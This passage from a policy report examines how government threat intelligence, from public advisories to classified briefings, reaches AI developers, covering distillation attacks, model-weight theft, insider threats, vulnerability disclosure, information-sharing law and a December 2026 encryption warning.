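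The advisory is weaker on evidence. The agencies write that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, but SecureWorld finds no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The companies' own reports support the broader accusation, but before relying on the details, a developer would want to see the underlying records, which a private briefing could provide.

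The agencies also recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because a distillation campaign may be spread over several of them. Competing AI companies already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, which SecureWorld overlooks when it says that they have no established way of doing this. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the channel at the hearing where Joyce also spoke. But he also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share, and said that it would be especially valuable for distillation. A holdout can read the agencies' recommendation for free, but it needs other companies' cooperation to follow it.

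General knowledge about distillation is easier to get. The Frontier Model Forum's published overview of the methods describes attempts to extract a model's written reasoning as among the most urgent. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains how distillation can serve different stages of training and why current defences are insufficient.

### Threats that developers have to piece together

For most other threats, such as insiders, a developer has to apply warnings that agencies wrote for somebody else. North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI published an advisory with signs that employers could look for, such as logins to one account from several IP addresses within a short time, or a worker asking for payment in cryptocurrency. In January 2025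 the FBI added that some workers used face-swapping software in video interviews, and that some had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and demanded a ransom once the company discovered them.

An AI developer can use this advice the next time it interviews a job candidate, and can check immediately whether anyone has copied its code to a personal account. But the warnings describe people who want a salary or a ransom. A spy who wants model weights would have good reason to accept an ordinary salary and avoid attention for years.

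Court cases can fill part of that gap. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. They alleged that Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Any developer can read the charges and check whether its own monitoring would have detected the same method.

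The table compares the most useful public warning for each of the main threats.

| Threat | Best public warning | What it gives | What it leaves out | Does it address AI developers as targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers stealing model weights | NSA, CISA and FBI on Salt Typhoon, 2025 | Exploited flaws, methods, addresses and detection rules | Any link to AI, and often how the hackers first got in | No |
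| Insiders and fraudulent remote workers | The FBI's January 2025 notice on North Korean workers | Hiring checks and signs of code theft | Patient spies who want secrets, not money | No |
| Supply-chain compromise | Joyce on TeamPCP, 2026 | The group's name and the kind of software it attacks | The affected package and indicators of compromise | Partly, as part of a wider group of AI users |
| Distillation attacks | NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation, 2026, which goes well beyond the April memo | Six named companies, their methods and warning signs | The underlying evidence | Yes |

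Public advisories reveal least about attackers who target model weights. There seems to be no public joint advisory about hackers who stole, or tried to steal, a frontier model's weights. A developer therefore has to judge for itself how relevant a campaign against phone companies is to its own risk.

The Salt Typhoon advisory matters to AI companies because they use the same kinds of network equipment it covers, and an intruder who captures an administrator's login could use it to get closer to the model weights. Stolen phone records could also help a foreign service work out which employees to approach. But the hackers were mainly collecting information about people, and the advisory doesn't describe how they would find a set of weights, get past its protections and copy out so much data.

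RAND, an independent research organisation, has extended its earlier work on model weights to algorithmic insights, the technical ideas behind a company's models. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and sets out five levels of security to match attackers of increasing ability. A developer can use RAND's findings to plan its defences, but they don't show which of the 44 methods a foreign intelligence service is using against AI companies now.

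## How and why do secret warnings become public?

If an intelligence agency found out how a foreign service was trying to steal model weights, its first report would be secret. A holdout developer would learn the contents only if officials decided, usually in several steps, to share them more widely. Members of a safety agreement would gain most from hearing first if those steps were slow or often ended before publication.

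### From secret report to public advisory

Suppose the agency in the invented case of the fake recruiters discovered the scheme by reading the hackers' private messages. Its analysts write a report and classify it to protect that access. The agency keeps control of the report even after other agencies have copies. The official American procedures for such warnings, *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, 2016), require everyone else to respect the originating agency's restrictions. An official who wants to show the material to a company has to approach that agency first, preferably early.

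The agency then considers what the hackers could work out from each detail. Several companies have already seen ten of the twelve network addresses in their own records, so publishing them would reveal little. The other two appear only in the hackers' messages, so if the agency published them, the hackers might realise that somebody was reading those messages. The agency can leave these two out, or wait until they appear in a less sensitive source, such as a victim's records.

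Next, writers produce the tear-line version. The US Treasury does something similar for banks. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), an audit covering 2023 and 2024, describes a Treasury office that collects intelligence about threats to the financial sector, has the department's intelligence staff verify it, and rewrites it at an unclassified level before sending it out.

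Rewriting a secret warning for public release can remove the details that made it useful. Treasury officials told the auditors that declassified warnings often arrived without any context. An engineer who receives only a network address can't tell whether it belonged to a spy or a petty criminal, or whether anyone has used it since last year.

An unclassified warning may still go to only a limited group. The FBI writes Private Industry Notifications, which describe a threat and the attackers' methods, and FLASH reports, which contain technical details for immediate use. ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ describe both as unclassified but restricted to authorised recipients. The FBI distributes them through its 56 field offices and InfraGard, a partnership programme that employees of private companies can apply to join.

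Another channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, is a free government service that sends indicators of compromise directly from one computer to another. Almost any company can join if it signs an agreement and connects a server, and it doesn't have to promise anything about AI safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), most of the indicators come from government agencies, and some originate in classified programmes. A holdout developer could therefore receive some downgraded intelligence as soon as the members did.

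The last step is a public advisory. Every agency that signs one has to accept the wording, which presumably adds time when 23 agencies sign. But delays begin well before that. One Treasury security team told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that information from CISA reached it several weeks or months after the attackers had become active. Being inside the government therefore does not guarantee an early warning.

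CISA used to run a more exclusive service, which gave classified indicators to approved security providers so that they could protect their customers. It closed the service in December 2023 and shared no classified indicators in 2024, having concluded that the likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. This is fairly strong evidence against offering classified indicators as a reward, but weaker evidence against secret briefings on an attacker's intentions, because the service was for automatic blocking and had little to do with explaining threats to executives.

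### Warnings to victims and targets

A company that hackers are already targeting may receive a warning before it is published. In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to set up a process for warning specific companies in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, that somebody was targeting them. Under the 2016 procedures from ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, agencies should also notify any other organisation outside the federal government if malicious activity has affected it or can reasonably be expected to. This includes AI developers, regardless of which agreements they have signed.

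An agency first decides whether its information is specific and serious enough to act on. If so, it opens a case in a shared tracking system, and the agencies involved decide who will contact the company, so that several of them don't do so separately. There are deadlines for both opening the case and making contact. The FBI can give a victim's employees temporary security clearances so they can see the classified details they need to stop the attack.

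Clearances for sharing cyber threat information with private individuals seem to be rare. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, and seven of the 19 people were still under investigation when the auditors counted. Most victims presumably receive an unclassified version of the warning.

The procedures also allow agencies not to notify a company when they lack the resources or a secure way to communicate, or when there is an "operational equity concern". That last phrase is broad enough to cover cases where warning the company would expose an intelligence operation. The procedures do not list a company's refusal to join a safety agreement as a reason for not notifying it.

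CISA has also warned companies about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Hours or days often pass between the break-in and the locking, so CISA can use tips from researchers and security firms to warn victims before their files are locked. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. Most of the tips are not secret intelligence, but companies didn't have to belong to any group to receive the warnings.

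The most valuable thing a government could tell a company is probably that spies are already inside its network. Under these procedures, a holdout should hear that too. Only members could hear some other warnings, mainly about attacks on other companies that might later reach the members themselves.

### Flaws that agencies report to vendors

American agencies sometimes discover a software flaw before the software's maker does. They can use it to spy on foreign targets or tell the maker, which will then fix it for everybody, including those targets. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the government's procedure for choosing between the two. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

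An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which circulates it to the other participants. Officials from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security then discuss how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could produce. The charter says that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. If the officials choose disclosure, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible. If they choose secrecy, they reconsider the flaw each year.

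The government tells the vendor about a flaw first, and everyone else benefits when the vendor releases an update. A holdout developer that runs Windows gets the same fix on the same day as a member. If the flaw is in the holdout's own software, the holdout is the vendor, and the government should contact it directly. Under the charter, disclosure doesn't depend on a vendor's other dealings with the government.

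The government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose has exceptions, including for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers. The government also reveals little about the results. ODNI reported in early 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years, but it did not say how many the government had kept secret.

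Members of a safety agreement would probably not hear about the flaws that agencies keep secret. An agency that wants to keep using a flaw has good reason not to tell engineers at half a dozen companies, who would want to fix it. In the best-known case, the NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that somebody had stolen its attack tool. The thieves published the tool that April, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

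### What the 2015 Act requires

Much American practice rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with CISA the agency but is a separate thing. U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, the relevant part of the Act, tells the intelligence director, the attorney general and the secretaries of defence and homeland security to issue procedures for sharing information at several levels:

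- Classified indicators and defensive measures go to representatives of organisations who hold the right clearances.
- Information that agencies can declassify goes to relevant organisations in unclassified form.
- Unclassified indicators go to relevant organisations, or to the public "if appropriate".
- Information about a threat to a particular organisation goes to that organisation, if appropriate, so that it can prevent or limit the harm.
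- Advice on good security practice goes out periodically through publication and direct outreach, with attention to the difficulties of small businesses.

The Act requires procedures that promote sharing, but it doesn't oblige an agency to release any particular warning. It also doesn't change the government's power to protect its sources and methods.

Several of the Act's other provisions affect the use of intelligence as a reward. A company that receives an indicator from the government must obey lawful restrictions on sharing it. Those restrictions therefore carry more legal weight than a Traffic Light Protocol label alone, although the provision sets no penalty for breaking them. The clause just before the U.S. Code section titled *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* adds that giving an indicator to one company creates no right for another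 to receive similar information, so a holdout couldn't use the Act to demand what its rivals got.

U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* states that the Act doesn't permit an agency to require a company to supply indicators in order to receive them. It doesn't mention requiring a safety agreement instead. The Act therefore neither authorises nor clearly rules out sharing indicators as a reward for signing such an agreement, and a government that wanted to do so would need to find its authority elsewhere.

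The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days from 30 January 2026, and the president signed another renewal on 3 February. That renewal covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further short extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026. The House's annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate's version would not, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants provisions on free speech in return for his support.

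Another lapse of the Act would mainly affect what companies tell the government and each other. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests when they share indicators, and the Congressional Research Service expects some to share less without those protections. Automated Indicator Sharing could probably continue, because the Department of Homeland Security was already building it under other powers before Congress passed the Act. But public advisories draw heavily on what companies report, so a long lapse could leave agencies with less to publish.

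So far the damage seems limited. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also wants Congress to add definitions covering distillation attacks. The Act's existing terms might cover them, but an AI developer's lawyers would probably rather not rely on that.

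### How long publication has taken

A member's possible lead time starts when the government knows something and ends when the public does. It is usually much shorter than the gap between an attack and a public warning, because nobody can brief a company about hackers the government hasn't noticed. Three well-known cases give publication dates but only partial information about when the government knew.

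| Case | Start of the activity | When the government knew | First public news | Detailed official advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows cryptography flaw | No attacks known before the fix | Unknown | 13 January 2020 | 14 January 2020 |
| Volt Typhoon | Mid-2021, and by 2019 in some networks | Reportedly around February 2023 | 24 May 2023 | 24 May 2023, then 7 February 2024 |
| Salt Typhoon | At least 2021 | Late spring or early summer 2024, by the FBI's account | September 2024 | 27 August 2025 |

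On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a flaw in how Windows checked digital signatures, which show that a program comes from its stated publisher. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a signature and pass off malicious software as genuine. The NSA had found the flaw and, unusually, said so publicly in an advisory it published the same day.

The day before the coordinated release, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft had already sent the fix to branches of the American military and other important customers, who had agreed to keep it secret. Microsoft replied that it gives some organisations early versions of updates only for testing. Either way, some recipients probably knew that a fix was coming. Neither the NSA nor Microsoft has said how much notice they had, or when the NSA found the flaw. Researchers published working demonstrations of the attack within about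 two days, so a company that delayed the update soon lost any benefit from the coordinated release.

Volt Typhoon is the industry name for Chinese state hackers who broke into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. Five Eyes agencies publicly described the group's methods on 24 May 2023, and Microsoft published its own account the same day. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies and Microsoft had detected the intruders in Guam around February, which suggests that those involved had a lead of about three months. The Five Eyes agencies thanked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several security firms for their help, so some large AI developers knew before the public did. There is no documentation of how much earlier they knew or whether other companies received private briefings.

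In February 2024 a second advisory revealed that the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. There is no public evidence that the government knew for most of that time, so people with access to secret intelligence may not have had a head start of that length. Some of the later delay may have been deliberate, because publishing earlier could have warned the hackers. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to remove the group's software from hundreds of hijacked American routers, and the government announced this only on 31 January 2024, a week before the advisory.

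The Salt Typhoon case is the clearest evidence that private warnings can come long before detailed public ones. The hackers had been active since at least 2021, but an FBI official said in December 2024 that the bureau had begun investigating in late spring and early summer that year. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September. In October the FBI and CISA confirmed they were investigating and said they had immediately notified the affected companies and shared information to help other potential victims. American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies published advice on hardening telephone networks in December. The full advisory, with network addresses and detection rules, followed in August 2025.

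A telephone company that the FBI briefed in June 2024 could have been about 14 months ahead of someone who waited for the advisory. But a competent outsider would have started looking in September and had official advice by December. The private notices remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how many of the addresses published in 2025 were in them. The companies that were warned early were warned because they were victims or likely victims, and there is no sign that they had to belong to any group.

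### Why agencies publish

The most important reason for agencies to publish warnings is that hackers can enter one company through another's equipment, software or staff accounts. An AI developer that has signed a safety agreement still depends on cloud providers, chip suppliers and contractors that have not signed one. If the government warns only the developer, hackers can still get in through a contractor.

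Hardly anyone at these companies can read a classified warning. The Department of Homeland Security authorised 256 individual clearances for private partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024, in a country with millions of businesses, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. Even a cleared employee may be unable to use the information, because moving an indicator from a secret network to an ordinary one is difficult. Officials at the Commerce and Justice departments told the auditors they had no workable way to do it for their own systems.

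Exposure also forces attackers to replace their internet addresses, rewrite their tools and sometimes abandon networks that took years to enter. CNAS (2026) argues that rapid sharing makes large-scale attacks more expensive in this way. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, has uploaded samples of foreign malware to VirusTotal, a website that security companies use to improve their products.

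Publication seems to make attackers lose time and money without making them give up, but how much they lose is uncertain. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit and published more than 3,000 indicators of its activity. Mandiant later found that the unit quickly moved to new infrastructure but was slow to return to its usual level of activity. Salt Typhoon barely seems to have paused after the press reports of autumn 2024. Between December and January, the security firm Recorded Future saw the group trying to break into more than a thousand Cisco devices.

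The Five Eyes agencies said in June that AI leaves defenders less time to react, and the 35 business groups whose letter Starks describes later made the same point to Congress. A week's lead is therefore more valuable to a member than it used to be, but the delay is also more dangerous for everyone who has to wait, so agencies face more pressure to publish early.

### Why agencies hold back

Attackers also read advisories. Once an agency publishes a list of addresses they use, they know which ones to abandon, and they may also learn which victims or security firms have detected them. A report that helps a thousand companies search their records may therefore make the attackers harder to find the following month. If a flaw has no fix yet, an advisory about it may teach more criminals how to use it.

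Losing a source can be worse. If the hackers in the invented case see the two missing addresses published, they may change how they communicate, and the agency will no longer hear about their next plan. The agency has to weigh the companies it could protect today against the warnings it would lose later. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because a successful decision to stay silent leaves no public evidence.

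Agencies may also keep a warning secret while they watch intruders, gather evidence for a prosecution, or prepare to remove them from many networks at once. These reasons are often temporary. An operation against a network of hijacked routers may take a few weeks, whereas a human informant may need protection for decades.

None of these reasons automatically favours briefing members instead of the public. AI companies employ many people whom foreign intelligence services would like to recruit, so a members' briefing could leak too. When a source is very sensitive, the agency may tell nobody. A members' briefing suits only material that is too sensitive for the public but safe enough to share with several competing companies.

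### Could the public stream shrink?

Officials can choose to publish less. The 2015 Act calls for public release only where appropriate, and the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General records that some federal bodies already prefer to share indicators only inside the government. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks and published its conclusions. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon at the time.

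A free warning service can also become restricted to paying members. CISA used to fund the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sent warnings to state and local governments without charge. The funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership. The change wasn't meant to reward good behaviour, but it shows that excluding non-payers from a warning service is practical, at least for the parts that aren't published elsewhere.

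Staff cuts are a less deliberate cause. CISA had lost roughly 1,000 employees by June 2025 (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Many of them were experienced, and the official who drove its ransomware warnings left later (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The agency plans to hire about 300 people. In October 2026 it began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

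There is some evidence that the cuts have reduced what CISA publishes. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts, and he blamed lower staffing and funding. He also said that NIST now adds explanatory details to only some newly reported software flaws. He is well placed to know, but he is only one source and gave no figures. Even if he is right, the most important publications may have continued. The main Salt Typhoon advisory and the 2026 advisory on distillation both came out after CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce.

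The number of Automated Indicator Sharing users had fallen by 65% from its 2020 peak, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG 2025), so much of the decline probably came before the cuts. Yet the department received about 10.3 million indicators and defensive measures through the system in 2024, up from 1.1 million the year before. The Commerce Department complained that many of the indicators it received lacked context, so a larger number of them doesn't necessarily give an AI developer more to act on.

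AI developers may be less exposed to CISA's decline than water companies are. The NSA led the 2024 guidance on AI and co-wrote the distillation advisory with the FBI and CISA. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible place in the AI security task force President Trump announced in October 2026. CISA's losses matter more for the ordinary software flaws and supplier break-ins that can also give attackers access to an AI company's systems.

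A drop in useful public warnings makes membership more valuable only if the number members receive falls by less. Suppose an agency produces ten useful warnings a year, gives all ten to members and publishes seven. Members have three that outsiders lack. If staff cuts reduce the total to six, of which the agency publishes four, the members' advantage falls to two. If the agency still produces ten but chooses to publish only four, the advantage rises from three to six.

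Cutting staff is therefore a poor way to make the reward attractive, because the people who prepare public advisories often also do work that private briefings need. Deliberately withholding information would work better, but only when the government alone controls it. Otherwise, allied agencies, security firms, journalists or victims could still publish it, as the Wall Street Journal did with Salt Typhoon. Withholding would also leave some of the members' own suppliers without a warning.

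## What stays classified, and which parts could an AI developer use?

The classified residue is the threat intelligence that security agencies hold but don't publish, so a holdout developer can't read it on a website. Nobody outside government can inspect it, but its main kinds are reasonably clear from what public advisories leave out, from the official procedures, and from a few occasions when officials have admitted to withholding something.

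| Kind of secret | Could a developer act on it? | Would a rewritten version serve as well? | Is it likely to become public later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agencies know | Hardly | Yes, if it gives the agency's level of confidence | Rarely, and sometimes not for decades |
| Which company or employee is a target | Yes, immediately | No, because rewriting removes the name | Seldom, unless the victim speaks |
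| Attackers' plans and abilities, including foreign AI programmes | Yes, mostly in directors' decisions | Usually | Methods often, plans less often |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Yes, immediately | Partly | Often, once somebody tells the maker |
| Weapons knowledge for testing models | Yes, in testing and filtering | Partly, as a test result | Very unlikely |

### How the agencies know

In the invented case of the fake recruiters, the agency learned of the scheme by reading the hackers' private messages. That is the most sensitive fact in its report but one of the least useful to the company, because an engineer would search the records for a network address the same way whether it came from an intercepted message or an informant.

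The source matters mainly for judging how far to believe the warning. A board that has to delay a product because of a suspected spy would want to know whether the agency has read the spy's orders or is guessing. It is usually enough for the agency to state how confident it is, although the board then has to take its word.

Secrets about sources also stay classified the longest. The 2009 executive order on classification automatically declassifies most records of lasting historical value after 25 years, but it lets agencies withhold records that would reveal a human source even after 50 years. A government could therefore keep this information from holdouts almost indefinitely, but members would gain little from it.

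### Who the attackers are targeting

The name of a targeted employee is probably the most useful thing a classified report could give a company. If the hackers' messages name the engineer who received the malicious coding test, the company can take that engineer's laptop off the network within the hour, cancel the logins and check what data was taken. Without the name, it has to search thousands of accounts.

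Rewriting this kind of intelligence to protect its source removes the details a security team needs. A warning about "an engineer at a leading AI company" gives the team almost nothing to act on.

A government would still struggle to use the names of targets as a reward, because the 2016 procedures already direct American agencies to warn likely targets, including developers that have declined to join. A target's name is also much less useful to anyone else, since a member that hears about an attempt on a rival learns that the industry is at risk, which it probably knew already.

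Intelligence about suspected insiders is harder to use. If an agency told a developer that it believed an employee worked for a foreign service, the company could quietly remove that person's access to the model weights, but this might alert the employee and reveal how the agency found out. The company would also be acting against an employee on evidence it may not have seen. Agencies need not write tear lines, the portions of a report cleared for wider release, for counterintelligence, so the agency might tell one director in person or not tell the company at all.

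### What attackers plan and what they can do

If a foreign intelligence service has moved a large team from stealing chip designs to stealing model weights, a one-sentence warning would be enough for an AI developer's board to bring forward a year of security spending. The full classified report might also name the team's commander and the building where it works, but those details would not change the board's decision.

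Agencies often publish attackers' methods eventually. In October 2026, for example, the NSA joined the FBI and others in an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government, who combine automated and hands-on techniques to target sensitive data. Agencies have less reason to publish attackers' plans, because the attackers would change a plan that was published before the attack, and afterwards it is mostly of historical interest. Members could therefore be the only ones briefed on a plan during the weeks when it matters. Of everything that stays classified, attack plans may be the best material for a members' briefing.

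A developer would also like to know what the strongest attackers can do, because each extra level of protection costs more than the last. Suppose an agency discovered that a foreign intelligence service could extract encryption keys from one brand of hardware security module. The developer would need only the advice to buy another brand. Publishing that advice would protect every customer, but other attackers would then know which brand to examine for weaknesses.

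Intelligence about foreign AI programmes could cover the quality of unreleased Chinese models, the number of chips used for them, and the techniques their developers lack. AI companies would want all of this, largely for commercial reasons. It has fewer security uses, though a laboratory that is stuck on a technique is likely to try to steal it. Some of this information becomes public when the foreign company releases its model.

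Governments might also hesitate to brief members on foreign progress because a company that learns a foreign rival is close behind may want to shorten its safety tests, which the agreement exists to prevent.

### Software flaws that agencies keep secret

An engineer who learned of a flaw unknown to the software's maker could immediately disconnect the product or watch it closely. An agency that still wanted to exploit the flaw could advise members to take a certain router off the internet without saying why, but a good security team would then examine the router and might find the flaw.

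AI has made that kind of examination much easier. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos model because it considered the model's hacking potential dangerous, and gave defenders controlled access first through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. A developer with such a model can search the products it relies on without help from any agency. It may sometimes find a flaw that an agency has kept secret, and the agency is then no longer the only one who knows about it, even though nobody has published or leaked it. If the developer tells the maker, the resulting update protects holdouts too.

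### Weapons knowledge for testing models

AI developers also need to know what their customers might do with a model, so many test whether their models could help somebody make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Testers who don't know how such a weapon works can judge only whether an answer sounds right, but a specialist who knows where earlier weapons programmes failed can tell whether the model has solved a difficult step or repeated a textbook. Many of these specialists work for governments, and much of what they know is classified.

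CSET argues that this knowledge should be used to test AI models. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, and the national laboratories to continue using classified datasets to assess what frontier models could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. That work builds on a 2024 agreement between the departments of Commerce and Energy. CSET cites nuclear testing as an example of a working partnership. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

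This kind of testing can keep the secrets within the government. Officials with clearances can question the model, compare its answers with what they know, and tell the company whether the model is dangerous without revealing how to build a bomb. But a bare result is hard to act on. Engineers who hear only that the model gave useful help with a radiological weapon may block many harmless physics questions and still miss dangerous ones.

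A government could refuse to test the models of a developer that stayed out of an agreement more easily than it could keep a warning from leaking, because testing takes the time of a small number of experts. But refusing would be an odd punishment, because a model that could help terrorists is just as dangerous if its developer didn't join, and officials would still have good reason to test it.

Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's body for countering weapons of mass destruction, argues for a permanent classified channel. She starts by contrasting cyber threats with biological ones. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and it is clear how a model's hacking ability could lead to misuse. Government and industry therefore have well-developed ways of sharing information about them, at least at the unclassified level.

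Biological attacks are rare, so companies have few incidents to compare. Hersman writes that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about the threat. Most information about who wants biological weapons, and how they might use AI to get them, is highly classified. A tear-line version of a report can hide its source, but the content can still be dangerous. If it specifies which laboratory step a company's model should refuse to explain, any reader can learn from it which step matters.

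Export controls also restrict the sharing of information that could help others make weapons. A company that shares a controlled finding risks civil and criminal penalties, so, as Hersman points out, saying nothing is safer.

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center with secure buildings, classified computers and cleared staff from government and AI companies. Agencies would share intelligence about people trying to misuse AI. Companies would share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and information about what their models can do, but not logs that identify users. The centre would also run classified tests of frontier models. Hersman would begin with biology. She sees an opening in a June 2026 presidential memorandum that calls for partnerships with AI companies, though it focuses on cyber threats.

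The contrast Hersman draws holds up well on the cyber side, where a holdout can read the Salt Typhoon advisory and join a free government service that sends out indicators. It is somewhat overstated on the biological side, because CSET reports that government testing with classified data was already under way. That testing shows what a model can do, but it doesn't help a company recognise a dangerous customer. To support her case for urgency, Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She acknowledges that it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon, so it is weak evidence about how soon the danger will arrive.

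Of the information that stays classified, weapons knowledge is the least likely to become public. The 2009 executive order lets agencies withhold the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction even after 50 years. But Hersman wants her centre to be able to take in new companies as the need arises, and would attract them with protection from lawsuits and export-control penalties. She does not suggest using access as a reward. The centre needs the companies' information as much as they need the government's, so excluding a company that held out would also mean losing what it knows about its own users.

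### The encryption warning of December 2026

When intelligence is too sensitive to share, CSET recommends passing on good practice without revealing the intelligence behind it. The American and British governments tried this publicly in December 2026.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves where software comes from. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

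The NSA gave detailed advice but said less about its reasons. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened these older methods. None of them was approved for those networks to begin with, so readers couldn't tell whether the NSA listed them because of the discoveries or as routine cleanup.

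Other agencies gave similar advice. NIST (2026) told organisations on 3 December to "aggressively accelerate" the switch and said it remained confident in its own post-quantum standards. Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

Britain's NCSC said more about the discovery itself. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able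 to exploit it.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the new standards do not have them. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the statement does not name the affected algorithms.

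The companies therefore knew before the government did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which names no sources, traces the private conversations back to the summer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the joint statement, since a weakness can reduce the computing power an attack needs while leaving the attack impractical. The administration asked the laboratories to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them paused.

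Other technology companies heard next. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026), which quotes Axios, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice after private briefings. Robinson's *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* adds SpaceX to the companies that signed a statement of support. Meta, another large AI developer, is on neither list, though officials may have briefed it too. The listed companies run much of the world's cloud computing, devices and internet traffic, which probably explains the choice better than any promise about AI safety would. Nobody has said how long before the public warning they were briefed.

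A holdout that read the public advice on 2 December got the main instruction, which was to change systems sooner. It didn't learn which algorithms to replace first or how much time it had. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their switch several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A company that knew only the British timetable could reasonably have aimed for 2030. Once the two laboratories announced their new date, any competitor could copy it, though it still wouldn't know the reason for the change.

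Keeping the reason secret made the advice easier to misread. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate results on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind several of the new standards, including a theoretical quantum attack. Anyone who assumed the NSA was referring to this attack might have lost faith in the new standards and put off the switch the agency wanted. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, had already advised against delay, because the attack needs far more computation than earlier attacks that are themselves impractical.

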